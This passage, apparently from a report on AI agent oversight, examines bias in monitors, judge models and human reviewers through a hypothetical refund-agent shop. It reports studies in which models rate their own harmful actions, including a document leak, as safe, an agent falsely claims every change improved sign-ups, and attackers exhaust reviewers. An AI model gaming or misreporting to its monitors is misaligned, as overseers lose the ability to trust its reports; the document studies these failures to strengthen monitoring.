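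An engineer who tests the monitor against the wording of the rule will find no errors, because the monitor holds exactly the refunds the rule describes. To find the bias, someone has to compare the held refunds with actual fraud separately for each kind of address.

The shop's email norm can also burden one group of customers. Once the agent has read a customer's record, it may email that customer only at her registered address. This protects most customers, but a woman with poor eyesight whose daughter handles her correspondence may never read the reply. The managers could solve this by letting customers register a second address.

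### Norms that nobody wrote

The shop's three norms limit how much the agent pays, whom it writes to and how long it takes. None forbids the agent to refuse a refund the shop owes, so an agent that rejected half of all justified complaints within an hour would comply with all three. The managers wrote the list, and customers might have put a norm against wrongful refusals first.

The list also has no norm against treating customers differently. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hiring, lending and medical triage, using matched profiles that differed only in a name suggesting a race and gender. It found small differences in four of the hiring conditions, where profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest. The shop's monitor would miss even a large difference of this kind because it checks one trace at a time, and each refusal may look reasonable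 by itself.

An organization that rents a monitor from a vendor may enforce norms it has never read. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that detect hate speech. The services defined their categories differently, and some gave no clear definition.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) argue that local communities should have more say in defining safety rules. They started from questions by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules suited to the local context, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. Fifteen models then judged the conversations in English and in ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for four of these fifteen models. F1 combines precision and recall, and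 a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Rules and conversation in English | Rules in English, conversation in an African language | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when the conversation was in an African language, and 11 did even worse when the rules were in an African language too. Locally chosen norms therefore help less if the monitor can't apply them in the local language. Some of the drop may come from translation errors, since Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The local experts also had limited influence, because they wrote the questions while GPT-5 wrote the rules.

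### Errors learned from annotators

Many classifiers learn what counts as a violation from examples that human annotators have labelled. If the annotators keep making the same mistake, the classifier learns to make it too.

The best-known case is hate speech detection on Twitter. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with annotators' ratings of toxicity, and that models trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect, so part of the problem was in the labelling. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

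Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic, and African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, gave anti-Black language scores that were closer to these annotators' ratings than to the others'.

Choosing better annotators won't always produce agreement. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used test cases that native speakers had written or checked. In French, individual annotators still labelled 55 per cent of the cases officially labelled harmless as hateful. A classifier that disagrees with the official label on such a case may be no more wrong than a French speaker who also disagrees with it.

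### Recent tests by language, dialect and identity

Training data can also mislead a classifier by containing too few examples from some groups. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. For each language, they measured how many harmless statements a system flagged and how much hate it missed when the hate contained no slurs or insults. The results for two recent models were:

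| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models had their lowest false positive rate in Hindi, but they also missed far more hate in Hindi than in any other language, so the low rate probably means that they understood less of the Hindi. A shop that compares only wrongful blocks across its customers' languages could mistake poor understanding of a language for better treatment of its speakers.

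These false positive rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the harmless statements were meant to resemble hateful ones. Both models are also designed to assess requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues have links to a company that builds such systems, though they didn't test its products.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that block harmful requests to image generators. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in Standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five other dialects. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in Standard American English. The rate rose to 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English, but hardly changed in Indian English and fell to about 8 per cent in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service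 wrongly flagged very few of the original prompts but missed more harmful ones in African American and Jamaican English.

Kim and colleagues then added random typing errors to the original prompts until the text had changed about as much as it had in the dialect versions. The typing errors didn't account for the increases, so the filter was reacting to the dialects and not just to unusual text. Retraining the filter on equal numbers of examples from each dialect removed the bias, which suggests that unbalanced training data caused it. One weakness is that a model wrote the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the prompts kept their meaning by translating them back, but this doesn't show that speakers of those dialects would write that way.

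Words for particular groups can also lead a classifier to flag harmless text. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. Most services also gave higher hate scores to sentences about minorities than to sentences that were identical except for the group named. The effect was strongest for gay, lesbian and transgender people, and small or absent for Latino and Asian people.

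The classifiers in these tests judged posts, prompts and chatbot replies, not agents' actions. The results show that a monitor could have such biases, but they don't measure how often it would wrongly block an action such as a refund.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 monitors that judge tool calls. They took 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, 868 of them safe, and translated only the user's request into five languages. The tool calls, their results and the correct labels stayed the same, so any change in a monitor's verdicts beyond its normal variation must come from the language. The table gives the results for four of the monitors.

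| Monitor | Safe steps blocked, request in English | Change in German | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 points | +0.5 points | Not tested |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 points | +2.8 points | +1.8 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 points | +4.1 points | +5.0 points |

TS-Guard, a model built to monitor agents, wrongly blocked about 50% more steps in German than in English. By contrast, ShieldAgent, another purpose-built monitor, blocked fewer safe steps in every other language than in English.

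The errors fell unevenly across requests, which the averages hide. When a request for a hotel in Paris was in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92 per cent of the 26 steps, compared with 12 per cent in English. For a customer, that request would fail completely, even though the average change for Turkish was under three points. The 1,220 steps came from only 58 requests, so a few requests strongly influence the results. Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work at the security company Kontext, acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

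Gemini gave the same verdicts even when it didn't receive the request. This protects it from bias based on the request's language, but it also means the request didn't help it decide whether an action was what the user wanted.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how government AI safety institutes also had judge models assess agents' traces in several languages. The institutes translated whole tasks, so the agent might behave differently in each language, which makes the judge's errors harder to isolate. A comparable test of how monitors' judgments vary with dialect or the customer's identity doesn't seem to exist yet.

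### Two regions with the same violation rate

Even a monitor that makes no mistakes can produce a biased record if the shop checks some regions more than others. Suppose the refund agent carries out 10,000 refund actions a month in each of two regions, north and south, and 2 per cent of them, or 200 per region, break a norm. Employees have time to check 4,000 actions. Because the southern office is larger, they check 1,000 random actions in the north and 3,000 in the south, and find 20 violations in the north and 60 in the south.

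A manager sees three times as many violations in the south as in the other region and divides the next 4,000 checks in the same proportion. Employees again check 3,000 actions in the south and 1,000 in the other region, and again find about 60 and 20 violations. The manager could repeat this for years without learning from the counts that both regions have the same violation rate.

The unequal checks make a violation in the south three times as likely to be detected as one in the north. If 1 per cent of the checks on permitted refunds lead to a wrongful hold, about 29 southern customers and 10 northern ones will get their money late. The north has more undetected violations, 180 compared with 140 in the south. If different suppliers provide the agents and the shop penalises them by the number of violations found, the southern supplier pays three times as much for the same conduct.

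In this simple case, the manager only has to divide the violations by the number of checks, since 20 out of 1,000 and 60 out of 3,000 are both 2 per cent. This no longer works if the monitor raises more false alarms in one region. Suppose it catches every violation, but its false positive rate is 1 per cent in the north and 4 per cent in the south, where many customers write in a language it handles badly. The shop starts with equal checks, counts every alarm as a violation, and divides each month's checks according to the previous month's alarms:

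| Month | Checks in the north | Checks in the south | Alarms in the north | Alarms in the south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 118 |
| 2 | 1,339 | 2,661 | 40 | 158 |
| 3 | 809 | 3,191 | 24 | 189 |

By the fourth month, the north gets only about 450 checks. The rate of alarms per check is 3 per cent in the north and 6 per cent in the south, which seems to confirm that the south is worse. Someone has to find out which alarms are correct before using them to plan more checks.

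### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Researchers know this problem from software that tells police where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled it with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour, which makes future patrols there more likely.

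When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on the starting counts and chance. If there are initially *r* red balls and *b* black ones, the red area's final share is a random draw from a Beta(*r*, *b*) distribution. With the shop's counts of 20 and 60, the north would most probably end up with 16 to 35 per cent of the checks, and almost certainly never get half. If each region began with one recorded violation, every split would be equally likely.

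Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates in two areas are 10 and 11 per cent, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. By their equations, once a few hundred incidents are on record, moving from an even split to nine patrols in ten for the second area would typically take billions of times as many incidents. The loop is much faster if patrols always go to the area with the highest count. Under that rule, the shop would send all 4,000 checks to the south in the second month and find nothing more in the north.

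Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the first should get 48 per cent of the patrols. According to the formula from Ensign and colleagues, it gets 46 per cent if residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, 38 per cent if they carry a tenth, and 9 per cent if they carry a hundredth. In the shop, customers will complain about late answers, but few will report a refund they received without approval, so the refund norm is more exposed to the loop than the 24-hour norm.

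The evidence from real police data is disputed. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program, on drug crime data from Oakland, California. The Markup (2021) reported that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar drug use across races. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, police would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

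PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both may have relied on the same uneven records. The Oakland study simulated what the algorithm would do with such data, so it doesn't show what happened on the streets.

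### Selective labels

Uneven checking is an example of a wider statistical problem called selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. A judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether he would miss his hearing, and a hospital may confirm a disease only in patients a doctor sends for testing. In the shop, employees must check a refund to learn whether it broke a norm.

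Without assumptions about the unchecked refunds, the shop cannot estimate the violation rate precisely. In the north, it found 20 violations in 1,000 checks. The other 9,000 refunds could all be permitted or all be violations, so the true rate there could be anywhere from 0.2 to 90.2 per cent. For the south, the range is 0.6 to 70.6 per cent. The estimate of 2 per cent for each region depends on employees having randomly chosen which refunds to check.

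If employees check some kinds of refund more often than others, the shop can correct for this by weighting each checked refund. If they check one in ten small refunds and one in two large ones, each checked small refund counts as ten and each checked large one as two. This correction fails if some refunds have no chance of being checked. For example, if employees never check refunds to customers of more than five years, there are no results for those refunds to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are common, because people never select the cases that seem obvious to them.

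The correction also fails if employees act on information that isn't in the record, such as an angry tone on the phone. The refunds they check may then differ from unchecked ones that look identical in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers in this case. A single answer requires assuming that the record accounts for which cases are checked and that every kind of case has some chance of being checked. Random audits would satisfy both conditions.

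### Differences between policing and monitoring agents

A complete trace includes every refund, whether or not anyone checks it, so the shop can go back and examine last year's refunds in the north. Crimes that nobody sees or reports, by contrast, usually leave no record for police to go back to. A rule checker can compare all 20,000 refunds with the 200-euro limit at almost no cost, so nobody has to choose between regions. Uneven checking is mainly a problem for norms that require an employee or an expensive judge model to check them, and for agents whose traces the organisation doesn't keep.

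Unlike two neighbourhoods, which have different residents, the two regions may also use the same agent, so a violation in the south is some evidence about how it will behave in the north. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent may respond differently to other languages, products or attackers.

Patrols don't change the crime rate in the policing model, but developers can use the violations they find to improve an agent. If most of their examples come from the south, the agent may improve mainly on southern complaints, which would make the violation rates unequal. Southern customers would still have more of their refunds wrongly held, and northern customers would still be affected by the mistakes that nobody had found.

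## Bias in judging models and human reviewers

Monitoring is still biased if refunds are checked equally often in both regions but the checker favours some agents over others. A judge model can be too lenient towards its own work, and an employee whose job is to correct the monitor may simply accept its verdicts.

### Models that judge their own actions

Of the ways to monitor the refund agent with a model, asking the agent itself takes the least computation. After each action, the software adds a question to the same conversation, such as "How risky was that, from 0 to 10?" The model has already processed the conversation, so most of that computation can be reused. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that this arrangement makes a model a worse monitor. They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more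 correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

They presented the same action in three ways:

- In a fresh context, a user's message in a new conversation contains the action and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the model's own earlier message contains the action, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

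Since the action stays the same, its style and quality can't explain a difference in the ratings. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released in 2024 and 2025. These were the main tasks:

| Task | What the model rated | Who produced the action |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Whether a patch was correct | The same model or another one |
| Repairing software that contained planted instructions | How risky the patch was, and whether to approve it | The same model or another one |
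| Handling company email under pressure | The risk of leaking confidential documents | The same model |
| 200 computer-use situations, half with phishing or scam emails | The risk of an action | Not the model that rated it |

In the first task, each software project's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.5.

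The monitor's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context, but about 8 or 11 in 100 when it rated a patch as its own. The near-perfect 0.99 suggests that these patches were fairly easy to judge.

The AUROC fell because the ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, and no single threshold can fully correct for that. If every rating had risen by two points, the AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have corrected for the increase by moving the threshold.

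In one of the tests with planted instructions, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented them. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before answering made no consistent difference.

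Telling a model who had written a patch had much less effect. Khullar and colleagues attributed the same insecure patches to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, always in a fresh context. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10. The label is only a claim in someone else's message, whereas in the other two formats the patch is part of the model's own output so far. They haven't identified the mechanism, but they suggest that training a model to behave as a coherent agent may distort its ratings of earlier steps, and they compare this with people's tendency to defend past decisions.

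The format alone doesn't explain the bias either. When the researchers inserted another model's patch as if the judge had written it, the bias was usually much weaker or absent, so models seem to recognise their own work in some way.

Developers can easily miss the problem because they usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of good and bad actions written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the previous-turn and same-turn formats. A developer who saw only that result would greatly overestimate how well a model rates its own patches, and might choose a threshold that lets many faulty ones through. The shop should test its monitor on refunds its own agent has requested, in the format it will use every day.

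The obvious remedy is to have the model judge in a fresh context, which restored the AUROC to 0.99 even though the same model wrote and judged the patches. However, the model then has to reread the action and the relevant history. For a refund, that may be only the order, the amount and the approval record, but for a task of several hundred steps it could be a long transcript. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so the size of the bias in long ones is unknown.

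### Preferences for an author, a length or a position

Researchers have found several other biases in judge models that are easy to confuse with self-attribution bias. Each needs a different test:

| Bias | The judge is more favourable when | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | The conversation presents the action as the judge's own earlier step | Show the same action in a fresh context |
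| Self-preference | The judge's own model wrote the text | Compare its rating with those of other judges |
| Family preference | A related model wrote the text | Compare its rating with those of unrelated judges |
| Length bias | The text is longer | Add words without adding content |
| Position bias | The text has a particular place in a list | Change the order |

Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares a judge's ranking of its own answer to a medical question with the ranking given by a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

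Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no preference among models for their own work when style was removed altogether. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences and then rate all the resulting sets from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten rated their own sets higher on average than the others. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best. After Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, the average preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges whose scores varied little, with at least 81 per cent falling on two neighbouring values for every criterion. Including them raises the average to 0.18 points.

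The two results are compatible if judges respond to features of their own writing that were present in the medical answers but not in the story sets. One such feature could be familiarity, or how predictable a text is to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference among the texts that each judge found most predictable, using a ratio in which 1 means none. The ratio was 1.03 for health questions and 1.48 for programming tasks, so familiarity may explain most of the bias for health but little of it for programming.

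Chae and colleagues also found that judges gave a set a score 0.43 points higher on average when told it was "your own selection" than when told it came from "another language model". All ten judges shifted in this direction, whether or not the label was true. This effect is small, as is the one Khullar and colleagues found, although the two results seem to conflict. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7 per cent of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5 per cent of a scale from 0 to 10. The label effect was smaller still for research proposals, and it reversed for ratings of their feasibility. Leaving out the author's name has no downside, so the shop should do it, but it shouldn't expect this to remove the larger biases.

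#### Length and position

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that self-preference also grew with answer length, perhaps because longer answers are harder to assess. This differs from ordinary length bias, in which a judge prefers longer answers whoever wrote them. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Ye and colleagues that found a preference for wordy answers, and one by Lin Shi and colleagues on position bias.

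A refund agent could benefit from length bias by attaching a long justification to each request. Giving the judge a form with fixed fields would prevent this, though the judge would then miss any relevant detail that has no field. Position matters only when a judge compares several items, such as when the shop wants to know which of three agents wrote the best reply. The shop can have the judge compare them again in a different order and disregard preferences that change, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

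#### Using a different model

A judge from another developer should avoid both self-attribution and self-preference. In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, the bias was concentrated in cases where the same model had written and rated the patch. Whether a related model is different enough is less clear:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three judges' preference for smaller models from their own family with the other judges' opinion of those models. The Gemma judge favoured its relative by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points less favourable than the others.
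- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images and text, found a preference in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that judges failed their own family's answers less often.

A bias of 3.8 points is small but can still do harm. If two suppliers' agents are equally good, a judging model with this bias would pick the agent related to it in about 54 of 100 comparisons. A shop that gives all its work to the agent that wins more comparisons would then usually choose the related one.

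Choosing a judge model from another developer doesn't guarantee independence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and warns that a simple comparison between model families mixes this bias with real differences in quality. Using a second developer also adds a contract and gives another company customers' data, and its model may be a worse judge. The shop could reasonably start with the same model in a fresh context and pay for an unrelated one where it has to compare suppliers.

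*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) explores a more technical remedy, altering the judge's internal activations to reduce unjustified self-preference. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have.

### Agents that mistake stagnation for progress

Even an unbiased judge fails if the trace lacks the evidence it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated sign-ups from features such as page size and number of steps. The agent proposed six changes per run, and one of three evaluators decided which to keep. The table gives averages over three runs, each starting at about 33 sign-ups.

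| What the evaluator used | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model's reading of the pages, the changes and its own past verdicts | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The number of sign-ups | 0%, by design | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In the first arrangement, the software accepted every claim, so the 56 per cent measures how often the agent's changes failed, not self-attribution bias. In one run, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three changes. It then added customer praise and an email box and described each as an improvement, although they reduced sign-ups to 91.

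The stronger model was a separate judge instructed to demand evidence and reject by default. The published rates imply that it accepted 9 of 18 changes, that 4 of those 9 made things worse, and that it rejected 3 of 8 real improvements. For example, it approved a short text about other customers above the sign-up button because the text seemed to add no clutter. The judge could not tell from reading the page how visitors would respond, and sign-ups fell by 10.

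Park and Choi then set a task in which the page showed whether the agent had succeeded, with requirements such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. This time, the same judge did not wrongly accept any changes. Half of the changes accepted based on the agent's own claim of success still achieved nothing. The judge's earlier errors therefore came mainly from missing information, which a fresh context would not have supplied.

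This was a small pilot with one agent and simulated visitors. Four bad changes out of nine is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 73 per cent. Park and Choi had also not finished setting their hypotheses in advance. But the conclusion is plausible for any task whose result does not appear in the trace.

The remedy is to check the agent's claims against records it can't write to. If the refund agent reports that it has resolved a complaint, the shop can check whether the payment arrived and whether the customer wrote again within a week. Someone has to connect these records and choose what to count, and a narrow measure can reward the wrong thing. In the experiment, removing the email verification step counted as an improvement because it raised sign-ups, although a real company might have gained only fake accounts. The gate also rejected any maintenance work that left the number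 unchanged.

The evaluator can withhold its figures from the agent, which gives the agent less information with which to game the measure. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether they had accepted each change, it averaged 110 sign-ups, compared with 113 when it also received the figures.

### Automation bias in human reviewers

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A manager at the shop would make an error of commission by refusing a legitimate refund because the monitor flagged it, and an error of omission by overlooking a suspicious refund because the monitor didn't flag it.

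The largest effects appear in medical studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
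|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group made far more mistakes when the advice was wrong. The system was fictitious, and the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable change in physicians' notes when a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This is evidence that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but the trial didn't deliberately give them wrong advice.

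Adding explanations to automated advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing an agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

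Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The shop therefore can't rely on a manager's confidence to decide which approvals to check again. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. They also included a larger share of time without typing, perhaps because participants were reading or thinking. A company that judges reviewers by how many clicks or comments they make could easily reward the less successful ones.

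An obvious failure made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

### Anchoring on the monitor's score

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or judgement a person receives. If the monitor shows a manager "fraud risk: 87 per cent" above a complaint, she may read the complaint as evidence of fraud. Asking her to decide before she sees the score should reduce this effect.

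Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of judging first with trainee teachers in China. One group judged each classroom situation before reading an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. The other group read the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were misleading. For these, judging first multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 1.91. For good recommendations, it multiplied the odds by an estimated 0.82, but the data were compatible with anything from a substantial decrease in the odds to a small increase.

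Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 50 per cent of the time when it is misleading and 80 per cent when it is good. By Yan's estimates, judging first would change these figures to about 66 and 77 per cent. It would then improve overall accuracy if more than about 18 per cent of the advice were wrong. When violations are rare, most alarms are false, so the advice a manager gets from alarms is wrong much more often than that.

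Letting people ask for advice when they want it seems to work less well. In the first experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right in 92.5 per cent of cases. When participants could choose whether to see its answer, they asked for it in about a quarter of cases and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

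Hiding the score from the shop's managers does not hide the monitor's verdict if they receive only flagged refunds. The shop would have to mix in unflagged refunds without marking which are which. Adding one for every flagged refund would double the number of reviews, so the shop might do this only for a sample. Recording a first judgement also takes time, so the method suits large refunds better than a queue of small ones.

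Judge models also anchor on labels they are shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had GPT-4.1 reassess 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of the labels when it didn't see them and 11.3 per cent when it did. On another 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3 per cent of the time without a label and 68.5 per cent with a false one. The shop should therefore withhold the first judge's verdict if it asks a second judge to recheck an alarm.

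A judging model can anchor on its own earlier verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model that assessed many criticisms of the same scientific paper seemed to repeat its first rating for later criticisms on similar subjects. The proposed remedy is to assess each item separately, which again means rereading the background material for each one. For the refund agent, judging each refund in a new context would prevent a suspicious first request from influencing the verdicts on the next twenty.

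### Fatigue and loss of skill

A reviewer who avoids both biases may still start approving everything after hours of reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitor that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. At one minute per action, the second would require more than eight hours of review a day, so it may be less safe than it looks. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

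Sending reviewers fewer cases is the most direct remedy, but some violations will then never reach a person. The shop can limit the resulting harm by reserving review for actions that are hard to reverse. Choosing those cases is uncertain because people disagree about what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For the largest refunds, the shop could ask two managers to decide separately, which would take twice the staff time.

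Attackers may also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. Someone who wanted a fraudulent refund approved could first submit dozens of legitimate requests for 201 euros. Limiting requests per customer would make this harder but could delay refunds for a business customer with many damaged deliveries.

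Over months, reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system wears down the skills supervision requires, and that people are least prepared for the rare cases where those skills matter most. Managers who only approve refunds may forget how a genuine complaint about a broken coffee machine usually reads. The shop could have them handle a few complaints a week from start to finish. This would leave less time for reviews, and the shop would have to check whether the practice helped managers catch more of the agent's mistakes.

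## Measuring and correcting bias while agents run

Even an unbiased judge model and an attentive manager can miss discrimination if they examine refunds one at a time. Suppose the shop divides its customers into group A, who write in the shop's language, and group B, who write in another. In one month, the refund agent grants 480 of 1,000 requests from group A and 360 of 1,000 from group B. Every refusal may follow the rules. For example, the agent might refuse group B whenever a receipt is missing but often use its discretion to waive the receipt for group A, a difference that appears only when someone counts many decisions together.

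### A 12-point gap

The approval rates are 48 and 36 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. If *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* its number of requests, the usual 95 per cent interval for the gap is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

This gives 12 ± 4.3 points, or about 8 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the agent had granted 24 of 50 requests from one group and 18 of 50 from the other, both rates would be unchanged, but the interval would run from −7 to 31 points, and the shop couldn't tell which group the agent favours. A shop that compares many pairs of groups should also expect false alarms, because about one interval in 20 will exclude zero even if the agent treats everyone alike.

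A real gap still doesn't prove unfair treatment. Suppose the shop's policy is stricter after a 30-day return period:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests within 30 days | 420 of 700 granted (60%) | 240 of 400 granted (60%) |
| Later requests | 60 of 300 granted (20%) | 120 of 600 granted (20%) |
| All requests | 480 of 1,000 granted (48%) | 360 of 1,000 granted (36%) |

Here the agent treated equally late requests alike, and the whole gap arises because group B's requests came later. The shop should ask why they were late. If it prints its return instructions in only one language, the problem lies with the shop and not the agent. Equal approval rates can also hide unfair treatment, for instance if group B had better claims but the agent approved them at the same rate.

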